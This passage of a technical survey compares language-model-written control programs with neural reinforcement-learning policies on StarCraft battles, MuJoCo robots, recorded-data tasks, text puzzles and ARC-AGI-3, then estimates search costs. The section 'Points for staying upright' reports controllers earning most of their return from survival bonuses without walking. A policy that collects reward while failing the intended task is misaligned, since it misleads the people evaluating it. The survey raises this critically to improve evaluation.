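Codex had more information than the reward alone, which explains much of this. It could read the conditions for winning in the source, and the recorded battles still showed each visible unit's health, so it could see that a tactic was losing units even though it received no penalty for each loss. A developer can therefore specify only the final outcome and leave out intermediate rewards, which are a common source of misdirected behavior, but someone still has to write an outcome test that captures what people want.

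### Larger armies and narrower views

The programs were much less adaptable when Codex could not run them. Zhang and colleagues took a program for 8m_vs_9m and asked Codex to revise it once for three other marine battles, using the source but no test runs. The original program could not run on these maps because its input changes length with the number of units. The last column gives the best published score from the 2021 and 2025 experiments, which trained a separate network on each map.

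| Map | Revised program | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 94.3 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 13.7 | 90 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0 | 100 |

Five against six is a harder ratio than eight against nine, but 27 against 30 is slightly easier, so the odds cannot explain the zero. The more likely cause is the size of the armies. One program for 8m_vs_9m starts by lining up the marines 0.8 map units apart, in an order fixed for eight marines. The line is 5.6 map units long, within the marines' firing range of 6. With the same spacing, 27 marines would stretch over almost 21 map units, and marines at opposite ends could not shoot the same enemy. One test battle would probably have exposed such a problem. The failure therefore shows the limits of revising without testing, and Codex might well write a good program for 27m_vs_30m if it had its usual 1,600 episodes.

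Changing how far units can see produced equally uneven results. When the range shrank from 9 map units to 5, the 8m_vs_9m program's win rate fell from 85 percent to 4, and an untested revision won 2 percent, while QMIX won 95 percent. When the range grew to 15, the original program won 98 percent of its battles, but Codex's revision won only 71 percent.

On the grid tasks, one revision made without testing was usually enough. Programs written for a 7-by-7-cell view scored 0 to 1 percent with a 5-by-5 view, mostly because they misread the shorter input. After one revision, they scored at least 98 percent. The rules of a grid world are simple enough to work out without testing, while the outcome of a StarCraft battle depends on many units acting at once.

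Merler and colleagues' results also suggest that source code helps much less when the model cannot experiment. They gave Claude Opus 5 the complete source and the same $20 budget, but it could not run its own tests and received only fixed reports of errors and failures. Its programs succeeded in 28 percent of episodes, compared with 84 percent when it could run code and choose what to test.

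## MuJoCo robots: where neural policies keep their lead

BipedalWalker, on which DreamerV3 beat Codex's programs, has only four motors. The robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research, are harder to control. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with 6 motors, and Ant has four legs and 8 motors. Humanoid requires a policy to coordinate 17 control variables, according to *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026). At every time step, the policy chooses a torque (a twisting force) for each motor. HalfCheetah has 20 time steps per simulated second and 1,000 per episode. Its reward at each time step is its forward speed in meters per second minus a small penalty for effort, so running at 4 meters per second throughout an episode earns a little under 4,000 points.

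A running robot has less room for error than a Pong paddle, which can be several pixels out of place and still return the ball. A slightly wrong push tilts the robot's body, and later torques have to correct for the tilt. The right torque for one motor also depends on what the rest of the body is doing. HalfCheetah has 17 sensor readings and six motors, so even a simple weighted sum of all the readings for each motor needs 102 weights. If-then rules can also make the force jump when a reading crosses a threshold. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best evolved program averaged 143.6 points on LunarLander, while PPO averaged 214, and attributes the difference to PPO's smooth policies.

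Exact constants matter more as the number of motors grows. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, a language model wrote programs and a numerical search tuned their constants. Compared with the language model's own constants, tuning raised the score, out of 1,000, from 533 to 591 on a pendulum with one motor, from 159 to 252 on a cheetah with six, and from 62 to 181 on a quadruped with twelve. The tuned cheetah ran at 2.5 meters per second, a quarter of the speed that earns full reward, even though its program only had to choose joint angles, which a separate controller converted to torques. The program's variable names are also misleading. It stores inputs four to six in a variable called "vel", but the first eight inputs are positions and the other nine are velocities.

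### Programs that train like networks

The strongest programs of the earlier period came from Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*. They made programs smooth enough to train with the same calculus-based methods as networks. In their language, a program is either a controller C or "if B then C else another program". For these tasks, a controller sets each torque to a constant plus a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and B tests whether another weighted sum is at least zero. During both training and use, the program blends the two branches instead of choosing one:

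output = σ(B) × C + (1 − σ(B)) × E,

where B now stands for the value of the weighted sum, E is the "else" branch, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If B is 0, each branch contributes half. If B is 3, C contributes 95 percent. A small change to any weight therefore makes only a small change to the torques.

Qiu and Zhu treated the program's structure in the same way, and their method needs no neural oracle. Training starts with a mixture of all programs up to a certain size and gives a weight to each choice the grammar allows. It alternates between adjusting the constants and adjusting these weights. At the end, the method keeps the choice with the largest weight at each point and trains the resulting program's constants further.

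The table compares these programs with neural networks and with two kinds of policy that copy the networks. The programs that copy the networks are written in Qiu and Zhu's language and found by a search like that of NDPS, the method from the 2018 racing experiments. The figures are average returns over three runs. The networks and the directly trained programs were each trained for three million environment steps.

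| Body | Neural network | Decision tree copied from network | Program copied from network | Program trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,627 | 2,810 | 3,569 | 10,773 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 3,504 | 4,875 | 5,680 |
| Walker2d | 4,752 | 1,714 | 3,672 | 5,178 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 2,995 | 1,646 | 3,535 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 334 | 335 | 340 |

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep RL algorithm suited to continuous commands, trained the networks for the first four bodies. The directly trained programs came within 3 percent of SAC on Ant and Hopper and beat it by 9 percent on Walker2d, but scored 26 percent lower on HalfCheetah.

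Copying the network caused much of the loss in the other programs. On HalfCheetah, the copied program scored 11,058 points below the network. The same language contains a program that scores 10,773, so at least 7,204 of those points are due to the search gap, meaning the search missed a better program. Qiu and Zhu also tried their own version of PROPEL and found no significant improvement over the NDPS-style search.

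In these programs, each HalfCheetah controller has 108 constants and each condition has 18, so a program with a single "if", which chooses between two controllers, has 234. How much a person could learn from reading them is debatable, but the programs show that a structure much simpler than a deep network can produce good torques once training has set enough constants.

### Formulas from a language model, weights from random search

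A linear policy is simpler still. It has no branches, and each torque is a weighted sum of the readings. Mania, Guy and Recht showed in 2018 that random search could find linear policies that competed with deep RL on MuJoCo's walking tasks. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), makes small random changes to the weights, measures the return and moves the weights in the directions that increased it.

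Ahmed and colleagues built the robot version of Code to Control on this method. Their language model writes formulas called features, and ARS fits a matrix W that combines them:

action = clip(W × features).

"Clip" cuts off any torque beyond what the motor allows. The language model, here Claude Opus 4.8, receives 40 recorded steps of random movement and writes 14 features. These are some of the features for HalfCheetah, in simplified notation:

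```
1
tanh(body_height / 0.2)
tanh(forward_speed)
tanh(back_thigh + back_shin + back_foot)
sin(0.3 * t)
```

The function tanh keeps large values between −1 and 1, and the sine of the step number t gives the controller a rhythm. W has one row for each motor and one column for each feature, or 84 weights in all. Take an invented row with a weight of 0.2 for the constant, 0.5 for the speed term and 0.9 for the sine, and zeros elsewhere. If those three features equal 1, 0.76 and 1, the sum is 1.48. With a motor limit of 1, the torque is 1. (The real method first rescales the features, so that the same change in any weight has a similar effect.)

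The language model writes six such lists independently, and the method keeps the one that scores highest after fitting. Unlike in the Atari experiments, the model does not revise a list based on its score.

The next table gives the results and the published scores that Ahmed and colleagues compared them with. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a deep RL method that trains on recorded data. The planner tests possible actions in the true simulator before each move. The last column repeats the scores of Qiu and Zhu's networks and adds their score for Reacher, where an arm must touch a target.

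| Body | Features and matrix | CQL | Planner with true simulator | Network trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,958.95 | −1.3 | 893.3 | 14,627 |
| Ant | 1,003.93 | 998.0 | 1,304.7 | 5,786 |
| Walker2d | 1,388.54 | 278.0 | 334.7 | 4,752 |
| Hopper | 1,155.40 | 137.4 | 229.1 | 3,634 |
| Swimmer | 320.53 | 28.4 | 317.8 | 335 |
| Humanoid | 472.92 | 393.3 | 1,860.7 | – |
| Reacher | −9.24 | −11.5 | −6.8 | −5.01 |

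The programs beat CQL on all ten of the paper's tasks and the planner on six. However, Ahmed and colleagues did not train PPO or SAC on these tasks, and CQL's score of −1.3 on HalfCheetah means that the robot made no forward progress. The programs earned 27 percent of the return of Qiu and Zhu's networks on HalfCheetah, 17 percent on Ant, 29 percent on Walker2d, 32 percent on Hopper and 96 percent on Swimmer. These percentages are approximate because Ahmed and colleagues do not say which version of each environment they used.

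HalfCheetah's return converts directly into speed. The program ran 212.55 meters in an episode, an average of 4.25 meters per second. A return of 14,627 requires more than 14 meters per second, over three times the program's speed.

Part of this gap comes from the features. Fourteen features cannot give each of the 17 readings its own weight, so the HalfCheetah list combines several joints. Suppose the back thigh rotates by 0.1 radians, the shin by −0.2 and the foot by 0.1. The sum of the three angles stays the same, and so does the only other feature that uses them, which compares the front and back legs and counts the shins at half weight. The controller therefore applies the same torques in both poses, whatever the weights. A different feature list could distinguish the poses, so this limitation is specific to the list and does not apply to Python programs in general. Ahmed and colleagues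 do not report how ARS performs on the raw readings, so it is unclear whether the language model's features helped at all.

In the fitted HalfCheetah controller, most of the largest weights were on features of the robot's current state, and the rhythmic features had smaller weights. The robot therefore runs mainly by reacting to its posture and speed rather than repeating a fixed pattern.

### Points for staying upright

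Humanoid's score of 472.92 came from rewards for staying upright rather than for walking. The controller's median displacement was −0.44 meters, so the robot ended up slightly behind where it started. It received 512 points in "alive" rewards, which the simulator gives at each step until the robot falls, and lost about 39 points to other parts of the reward. If the simulator gave its standard 5 points per step, the robot stayed up for only about 102 of a possible 1,000 steps.

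Hopper, Walker2d and Ant also give points for staying alive, at a standard rate of 1 per step. Surviving a full episode of 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points, which is most of what Ahmed and colleagues' Hopper and Walker2d controllers scored. In that time, the Hopper controller moved 1.46 meters and the Walker2d controller 3.12. If the program and the network both survived throughout, subtracting those 1,000 points leaves the Hopper program with 155 points and the network with 2,634, so the program falls from 32 percent of the network's score to 6 percent. On Ant, the program is left with 4 points and the network with 4,786.

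Neural networks can collect the same reward without walking, as CQL's score of 998 on Ant suggests, so an evaluation of walking needs to measure distance as well as return. In a safety comparison, a controller's reward for standing still is not evidence that it can walk safely.

### A gait plus planning

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng gave Codex the Ant task. Its first program moved the left and right legs in opposite rhythms, with feedback that pulled each joint toward a target angle, and scored 2,292. Codex then added corrections for turning and a more complicated rhythm, which raised the score to 3,162 after 50,000 environment steps. That is 55 percent of the score of Qiu and Zhu's network. Programs can close much of the remaining gap if they are allowed to run a simulator while they act.

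Tuning the rhythm further did not reliably help, so Codex added planning. At each step, the new program takes the gait's torques and tests dozens of short sequences of small corrections to them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. It applies the first correction from the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Over five episodes, this version averaged 6,006 on Ant, 4 percent above Qiu and Zhu's network. A similar program averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, 19 percent below the network's score on that task.

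Starting from a gait seems to have been essential for Codex's planner. The planner in the Code to Control comparison also had the true simulator but no starting gait, and it scored only 1,305 on Ant and 893 on HalfCheetah. Codex's planner only has to improve a movement that already works, rather than find one that coordinates every joint from scratch.

Planning makes the program take more computation to run. One version simulated 48 sequences of 8 steps each for every real step, and *Learning Beyond Gradients* does not count these 384 simulated steps as environment steps. The approach also needs an accurate model of the body, which is harder to obtain for a physical robot. A reader can no longer work out the torques from the program's text alone, because they depend on the simulations.

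### Recorded data: mazes, kitchens, legs and hands

D4RL is a collection of recorded robot and maze data for testing methods that learn only from such recordings. Zhang and colleagues gave Codex these recordings and the simulators' source code, and it wrote programs without running them in the simulator. Scores are normalized, usually so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. For each group of tasks, the table compares the programs' average score with that of the best of six neural methods.

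| Group | What the policy controls | Best neural method | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (3 datasets) | A ball rolling through a maze | 62.0 (CQL) | 176.9 |
| AntMaze (6) | Ant walking through a maze | 63.0 (IQL) | 71.7 |
| Kitchen (2) | A robot arm doing four chores | 54.4 (IQL) | 90.2 |
| Locomotion (9) | HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d | 80.6 (CQL) | 59.9 |
| Adroit (6) | A robot hand using a pen, hammer or door | 34.8 (behavior cloning) | 17.4 |

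IQL (implicit Q-learning) is another deep RL method that learns from recorded data, and behavior cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues took the neural scores from earlier work instead of retraining the networks.

The largest win came in Maze2D, where the policy controls the ball's acceleration in two directions and earns reward for every step it spends near the goal. The program divides the route into waypoints and applies a short rule to approach each one. For the last waypoint, the rule is approximately

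desired speed = min(maximum speed, a × distance to goal)

acceleration = clip(b × (desired velocity − actual velocity) + c × actual velocity),

where a, b and c are constants and the last term makes up for drag. With a = 2, a ball half a unit from the goal should move at speed 1. If it is moving at 1.5, the rule slows it down. If it overshoots, the desired velocity points backward and the ball brakes. In recorded situations where the ball was near the goal but moving away from its center, the program's commands opposed the motion 99.87 percent of the time, compared with 28.64 percent for the recorded actions. The program can therefore far outperform the recordings it learned from.

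The Kitchen result depends on access to the source code. A recorded reward shows that the arm finished a chore but not which one, and Codex learned from the source how to identify the chore. It could then sort the recorded movements by object and replay the right ones. Without the source, the programs averaged 50.8 across the two datasets (60.75 and 40.92), slightly below IQL.

AntMaze combines both kinds of difficulty, because the program must choose a route and move eight joints. The programs beat IQL by less than 9 points on average, and their results varied widely between attempts. On one of the large mazes, the average score was 54.0, with a standard deviation of 37.7. The score depends on reaching the goal, so a program can do well with a gait that would be too slow for the running tasks.

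On the locomotion tasks, the gap between the programs and CQL depended heavily on how the data was collected. Three of the nine datasets are "medium-replay" sets, which record a network while it was still learning and so mix good actions with bad ones. On these, the programs averaged 26.3 and CQL averaged 72.6. On the other six, the programs averaged 76.7 and CQL averaged 84.6. The three replay datasets therefore account for about three quarters of the programs' deficit. Much of the deficit seems to come from failing to separate good actions from bad ones, and less from an inability to produce precise torques.

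One HalfCheetah program shows why the quality of the recordings mattered so much. Codex used kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the torques in a state s from its similarity to recorded states:

torques(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(s, sᵢ),

where k is larger when s and the recorded state sᵢ are more alike, and the method fits the coefficients αᵢ to the data. With only ten recorded episodes, this program scored 41.0, about the same as the recordings themselves. CQL scored 40.9 with the same ten episodes, and the other five neural methods scored less. With all 1,000 episodes, Codex's program reached only 42.7, while CQL reached 49.1. The program copied the recorded behavior efficiently but hardly improved on it. It is code in a literal sense, though a long list of fitted coefficients is a different thing from the short rule for the maze.

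The hand tasks were difficult for every method. On the hammer and door datasets, the programs scored between 0.8 and 1.1, and most neural methods also scored below 10. Nearly all of the programs' average came from the pen task, where they scored 70.5 with recordings of human demonstrations, compared with 109.9 for behavior cloning. Their overall average of 17.4 was still slightly above CQL's 15.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that precise continuous control remains difficult for these programs even with access to the source code.

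### Programs that choose among neural skills

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar division. It tests PromptPO, a method that uses a language model to write policies, against the best of PPO, SAC and TD3, another deep RL algorithm, on six MuJoCo tasks. PromptPO struggled when it had to set joint torques but did well when the actions were easier to reason about in words. A route through a maze has a few corners that a programmer can name, and a simple rule can correct small errors between them, but running can't be divided up this way.

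One response is to use networks to move the joints and a program to set the direction. Qiu and Zhu tested this with Ant in a cross-shaped maze with three possible goals. They first trained four networks, one each for walking up, down, left and right. Their method then learned a program that blends these skills according to the robot's position and the goal. One branch uses 95 percent "up" and 5 percent "left".

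The next table shows the final distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance. The neural chooser is a network that combines the same trained skills.

| Task | Program setting torques | Program choosing neural skills | Neural chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a cross-shaped maze | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ant walking to a random goal | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah jumping hurdles | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
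| Arm pushing an object | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The program that set torques directly barely brought Ant closer to its goals, although Qiu and Zhu's programs in the same form had nearly matched SAC when Ant only had to run. When the program chose among neural skills instead, it did about as well as a neural network choosing among them on both Ant tasks, and better on the other two tasks. So a developer could replace the network that chooses the route with a program without losing return, at least on these tasks.

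For longer tasks, Qiu and Zhu also used a logic solver to plan a path over a coarse map, then trained a small program for each leg. Theirs was the only one of three methods to solve two tasks in which Ant must push a block out of its way or into a gap. People had to supply the map, the start, the goal and a description of what each skill does.

As with the object lists in Atari, a proof about the program does not cover the software it relies on. A reader could prove that the program never favors "right" near a certain wall, but the network for "up" might still make the robot stumble into that wall.

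## Text and puzzle games: programs against language-model agents

The neural networks that still outscored programs on MuJoCo's running tasks had trained for millions of steps on a single robot. The most capable agents of 2026 are language models, which can play a new game without training on it. A developer who wants readable behavior from such an agent would be replacing a language model with a program, so programs have to match language models' scores too. Text games suit this comparison because neither programs nor language models need a vision system to read the board. A large language model also costs money at every move, whereas a trained deep RL network is cheap to run.

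### AutoHarness: a small model writes the whole policy

Language models often break a game's rules when they play directly. In a chess competition on the platform Kaggle, 78 percent of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses came from illegal moves. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had this model write code to check its moves and, in the most extreme version, code that plays the game by itself. They tested the complete policies on 16 one-player games from TextArena, a collection of text games. The search works as follows:

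1. Gemini-2.5-Flash receives a description of the game and writes two Python functions. One reads the board as text and proposes a move, and the other decides whether a given move is legal.
2. The code plays in ten copies of the game until it makes an illegal move, crashes or reaches 1,000 steps.
3. The method gives the code a score, H.
4. The model receives up to five failed steps with their error messages and rewrites the code.
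5. The method keeps every version and picks the next one to revise by Thompson sampling, which favors versions that have scored well but sometimes tries one whose potential is still uncertain.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to 256 iterations.

An illegal move makes H zero. Otherwise,

H = 0.5 + 0.5r,

where r is the reward at the end of the game, from 0 to 1. A program that follows the rules and earns nothing still scores 0.5, so the search learns to play legally before it learns to play well. The average search took 89.4 iterations and reached an H of 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.88. In 20 test runs of each game, the programs averaged 0.870, so they kept nearly all of their training performance.

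The Minesweeper program shows what such a policy looks like. In simplified notation:

```
if no cell is open: open a cell near the center
else if some cell is provably safe: open it
else: open the cell with the lowest estimated risk
```

Each number on the board is the count of mines in the neighboring cells. Suppose one number shows that there is exactly one mine among cells A and B, and another shows that there is exactly one among A, B and C. The mine must be in A or B, so C is safe. The program applies this rule to every pair of numbers until it can deduce nothing more. When it has to guess, it averages the risks that the neighboring numbers imply, which is quick but does not give the true probability. For cells that touch no number, it assumes the board contains 10 mines. That constant is in the code, so a reader can see that these guesses would be poor on a board with many more mines.

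### Peg Jump decides the ranking

The next table gives average rewards for the eight games on which the program and GPT-5.2-High (GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning) scored differently. Both scored 1.000 on the other eight, including Sudoku and Mastermind. The last three columns give the rewards of language models that played directly.

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2-High | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
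|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.682 | 0.325 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 | 0.103 | 0.107 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 | 0.330 | 0.410 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 | 0.201 | 0.398 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.707 | 0.673 |

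The programs had the highest average, but they outscored GPT-5.2-High in only three games and scored lower in five. Their lead depends on large differences in a few games. Without Peg Jump, in which the player removes pegs by jumping over them, GPT-5.2-High would be ahead by 0.872 to 0.861. Most of the programs' losses are just as uncertain, because Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game to save money. In Secretary, GPT-5.2-High's 0.800 could be four successes in five attempts, which is no real evidence of an advantage over the program's 0.750. The exception is Bandit, in which the player has to find out by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. The program scored less than half as much as GPT-5.2-High in that game.

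The clearest comparison is between Gemini-2.5-Flash and the programs it wrote, since the same model produced both results. The model averaged 0.673 when it played directly, and its programs averaged 0.870. Practice explains some of this difference. The search could test each program many times and use its mistakes to improve it, while the language models started every game with no experience of it. Lou and colleagues had also removed the lists of legal moves from some games, so a model playing directly had to work out rules that error messages had revealed during the search.

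All of these models have been replaced by newer ones. A stronger model might solve Peg Jump directly and might also write a better Bandit program, so the ranking could change in either direction. The scores of 0.870 and 0.844 are close enough to conclude that programs could match a strong language model of early 2026 on these puzzles, but they don't show whether programs can match newer models.

### What it costs to play

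Running the finished programs cost almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2, with and without extra reasoning, cost about $640. Those tests comprised 240 runs, so the average run cost $2.67. Lou and colleagues do not report the price of the search. If finding a program costs S, and each run costs m with a language model and p with the program, the program becomes cheaper after

n = S / (m − p)

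runs. With m at $2.67 and p near zero, a search that cost $50 would pay for itself after 19 runs.

A program saves much less money when a cheap model can play the game. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a language model played simple board games directly for 0.1 to 0.5 cents per game. At half a cent, the same $50 search would need 10,000 games to pay for itself. Speed and predictability might then be better reasons than price to use a program.

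### Two-player games: readable rules plus search

Lou and colleagues did not try to write complete policies for two-player games. A good move in these games depends on the opponent's reply, so choosing one often requires searching possible continuations during play. To search, the code would also need a model of the game's rules, which they considered difficult to write for text games.

Gemini-2.5-Flash instead chose the moves, and the generated code rejected illegal ones. With this help, the model won 56.3 percent of its games against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2 percent. The code had made no errors in separate tests on 145 games, but it was less reliable in some one-player games. In Fifteen Puzzle, 3.4 percent of Gemini-2.5-Flash's moves were still illegal despite the code's checks. The tests may not have included the kinds of mistakes that a language model makes.

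*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) had already combined written rules with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a description of a game and records of five plays of it, then wrote a code world model, a Python program that lists the legal moves and computes the effect of each. Automatic tests compared the program with the records, and Gemini corrected it until every test passed or the budget ran out. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations, concentrating on the moves that had done best in earlier simulations.

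In nine of ten games, this combination did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. The table covers the five games in which both players see the full game state. The researchers invented two of the variants, generalized tic-tac-toe and generalized chess, so they could not have been in Gemini's training data.

| Game | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 200 | Wins by forfeit | Wins against the same search with the true rules, out of 200 |
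|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0 (200 draws) |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125 |
| Generalized chess | 200 | 189 | 67 (73 draws) |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 |

A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to answer, and the game software did not show which moves were legal. The wins in backgammon and most of those in generalized chess therefore show that the program followed the rules better than Gemini, not that it had a better strategy. The results in Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence of strong play. The method failed to learn the rules of gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, even after 500 calls to the language model.

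Readable rules don't make an agent's policy readable. Someone who reads the Connect Four program can check that a piece falls to the lowest empty cell and that four in a row wins. They can't tell from the text which move the agent will choose, because that depends on simulations, as with Codex's planner for Ant. Lehrach and colleagues also used PPO to train neural networks with the written rules as the environment. Those agents matched or beat Gemini too, but their policies were ordinary networks, so only the rules were readable.

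Errors in the generated rules can also be hard to find. In backgammon, the generated program predicted 99.93 percent of test transitions correctly, yet the agent using it lost 185 of 200 games to an agent that ran the same search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues do not explain this result.

Aguilar Martín showed how a nearly perfect model can lose. He took a small board game and added a tiebreak based on the pieces left when the game reaches its move limit. This rule decided 2.5 percent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. An agent whose model lacked the rule won only 40.4 percent of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5 percent when both sides had them. The model had passed its tests because they used random games. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm as

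danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ,

where the play cost is the loss in win rate (here 0.091), rarity is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With 20 games, there is a 60 percent chance that the test never triggers the tiebreak, and the expected loss is about 5.5 percentage points. With 100 games, the chance falls to 8 percent and the expected loss to 0.7 points.

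Testing a model on more random games becomes impractical when a rule very rarely comes into play. In a game designed to show this, a faulty model passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. Developers should therefore test a written model on the situations that competent players reach.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games

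ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of abstract grid games without instructions. A model can read or remember the rules of chess and Sudoku, but in these games the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions used on each completed level with a human baseline, so experiments count against the player.

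At the launch, the best language model scored 0.50 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special test setup to reach 100 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The setup greatly affects the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier model scored at most 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, but reached 99.9 percent with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The notes were readable and looked much like code, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to a mechanism. The hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize could not see, was evidently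 important to the higher score.

In both setups, GPT-6 Astra chose its actions directly and could not run code. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote different tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added code for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened.

Some leading community entries also write programs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden games used for official scores. Tycho scored 100 percent with a language model that can have another agent build an executable model of the game. baseline1 always builds such a model and scored 99.0 percent. A language model still directs play in both entries.

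*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether the programs were responsible for such scores. One version of the agent only had to describe the game in text. Another had to write a program, simplify it repeatedly and check that it reproduced everything observed so far. Both could run Python at any time. The table gives scores in percent and price-weighted token use in millions.

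| Model and reasoning effort | Text: score | Checked program: score | Text: tokens | Checked program: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 39.16 | 81.30 | 147.65 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 74.78 | 68.16 | 222.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | 98.97 | 32.32 | 90.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | 98.77 | 30.60 | 103.49 |

The checked program helped every time, but far less than using a stronger model did. At maximum effort, the versions with and without the program both completed all 183 levels, but the version with it used more than three times as many tokens. Each result comes from a single run per game, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released after these games became public, so it may have seen them in training.

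Writing a program did not save money here because the agent played each game only once and used the language model throughout. The scoring also leaves little room for an AutoHarness-style search. The human baseline averages about 94 actions per level, while that search took 89 iterations on average, and each iteration can use 1,000 steps.

Programs competed best when a developer could practice on a fixed game and then reuse the resulting program. On closed puzzles with fixed rules, a separate search for each game produced programs about as good as a strong language model. The TextArena tests left out nine games that require free conversation, such as Mafia. In unfamiliar games, the leading agents used code as a tool, and none handed control to a finished program.

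## How search cost grows with task complexity

Finding the Pong controller took seven language-model calls, while some Karel searches tested a million programs without solving the task. A developer who faces months of searching will probably deploy a neural network instead, so it matters how quickly search time grows as tasks get harder. Each symbol added to a program multiplies the number of possible programs, but a search rarely has to try them all.

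### Counting the programs

The Karel robot has five actions, so there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible sequences of ten actions and 5²⁰ (about 9.5 × 10¹³) of twenty. At 1,000 tests a second, a computer would take 2.7 hours to test every ten-action sequence and about 3,000 years to test every twenty-action sequence.

Conditions and loops make the count grow faster still. Karel's grammar has ten conditions (five sensor tests, each with or without "not") and twenty repeat counts. Let N(d) be the number of single statements with at most d levels of nesting, so that N(0) = 5, the plain actions. A "while" or an "if" joins one of ten conditions to a simpler statement, a "repeat" joins one of twenty counts to a simpler statement, and an "if-else" needs a condition and two simpler statements. Therefore

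N(d + 1) = 5 + 40 N(d) + 10 N(d)².

This gives 455 statements with one level of nesting, which would take half a second to test. Two levels give about 2.1 million statements, which would take 35 minutes, and three give 4.4 × 10¹³, which would take about 1,400 years.

Choosing a program's numeric constants makes the search larger still. If each of the five blanks in the thermostat sketch can take 100 values, the sketch has ten billion versions, and testing them all would take 116 days. Numerical methods avoid trying every value, because the return often changes smoothly as a constant changes. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* used a separate optimizer to fit the constants, and the language model then needed less than a tenth as many search steps to reach a given score. However, the optimizer tried 100 sets of constants per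 program. For a single running program, with ten episodes of 1,000 steps for each set, that comes to a million environment steps.

The counts overstate the difficulty somewhat, because many different programs behave identically. Turning left and then right, for example, leaves Karel's robot where it was. Moraes and Lelis (2024), in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, argue that searches waste many tests on such duplicates. They build a library of program parts and swap in parts from it, so that a change to a program's text is more likely to change its behavior.

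### Why small edits give little guidance

A search could avoid most of these programs if the return rose steadily as a program got closer to a solution, but often it doesn't. For example, on a layout where the DoorKey program shown earlier succeeds, deleting "pickMarker" reduces the return from 1 to 0. The robot still reaches the key and turns left, but the second loop ends immediately because the robot is standing on a marker, and the robot then puts down another marker in the wrong room. Many other edits don't change the return, so it can't be used to judge whether they helped.

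Policies are also harder to test than spreadsheet formulas and other programs that people specify by example. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) notes that each candidate policy has to run in an environment, which takes a lot of computation. When the examples are fixed, a search can also discard any expression that gives the same outputs as one it has already tried. A search for policies has no fixed examples to compare outputs on, because a policy's actions determine what it sees next.

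### Four ways to cut the cost

A sketch removes most programs before the search begins. The DoorKey program has five statements in sequence, with up to two levels of nesting, and the language contains about 4 × 10³¹ programs of that size. If a person fixes everything except the bodies of the two loops and allows 455 possible statements for each, only 207,025 programs remain, which would take three and a half minutes to test. If the search can also use the reward for the key to check whether the first loop works, it can fill in the loop bodies one at a time, with at most 455 + 455 = 910 tests.

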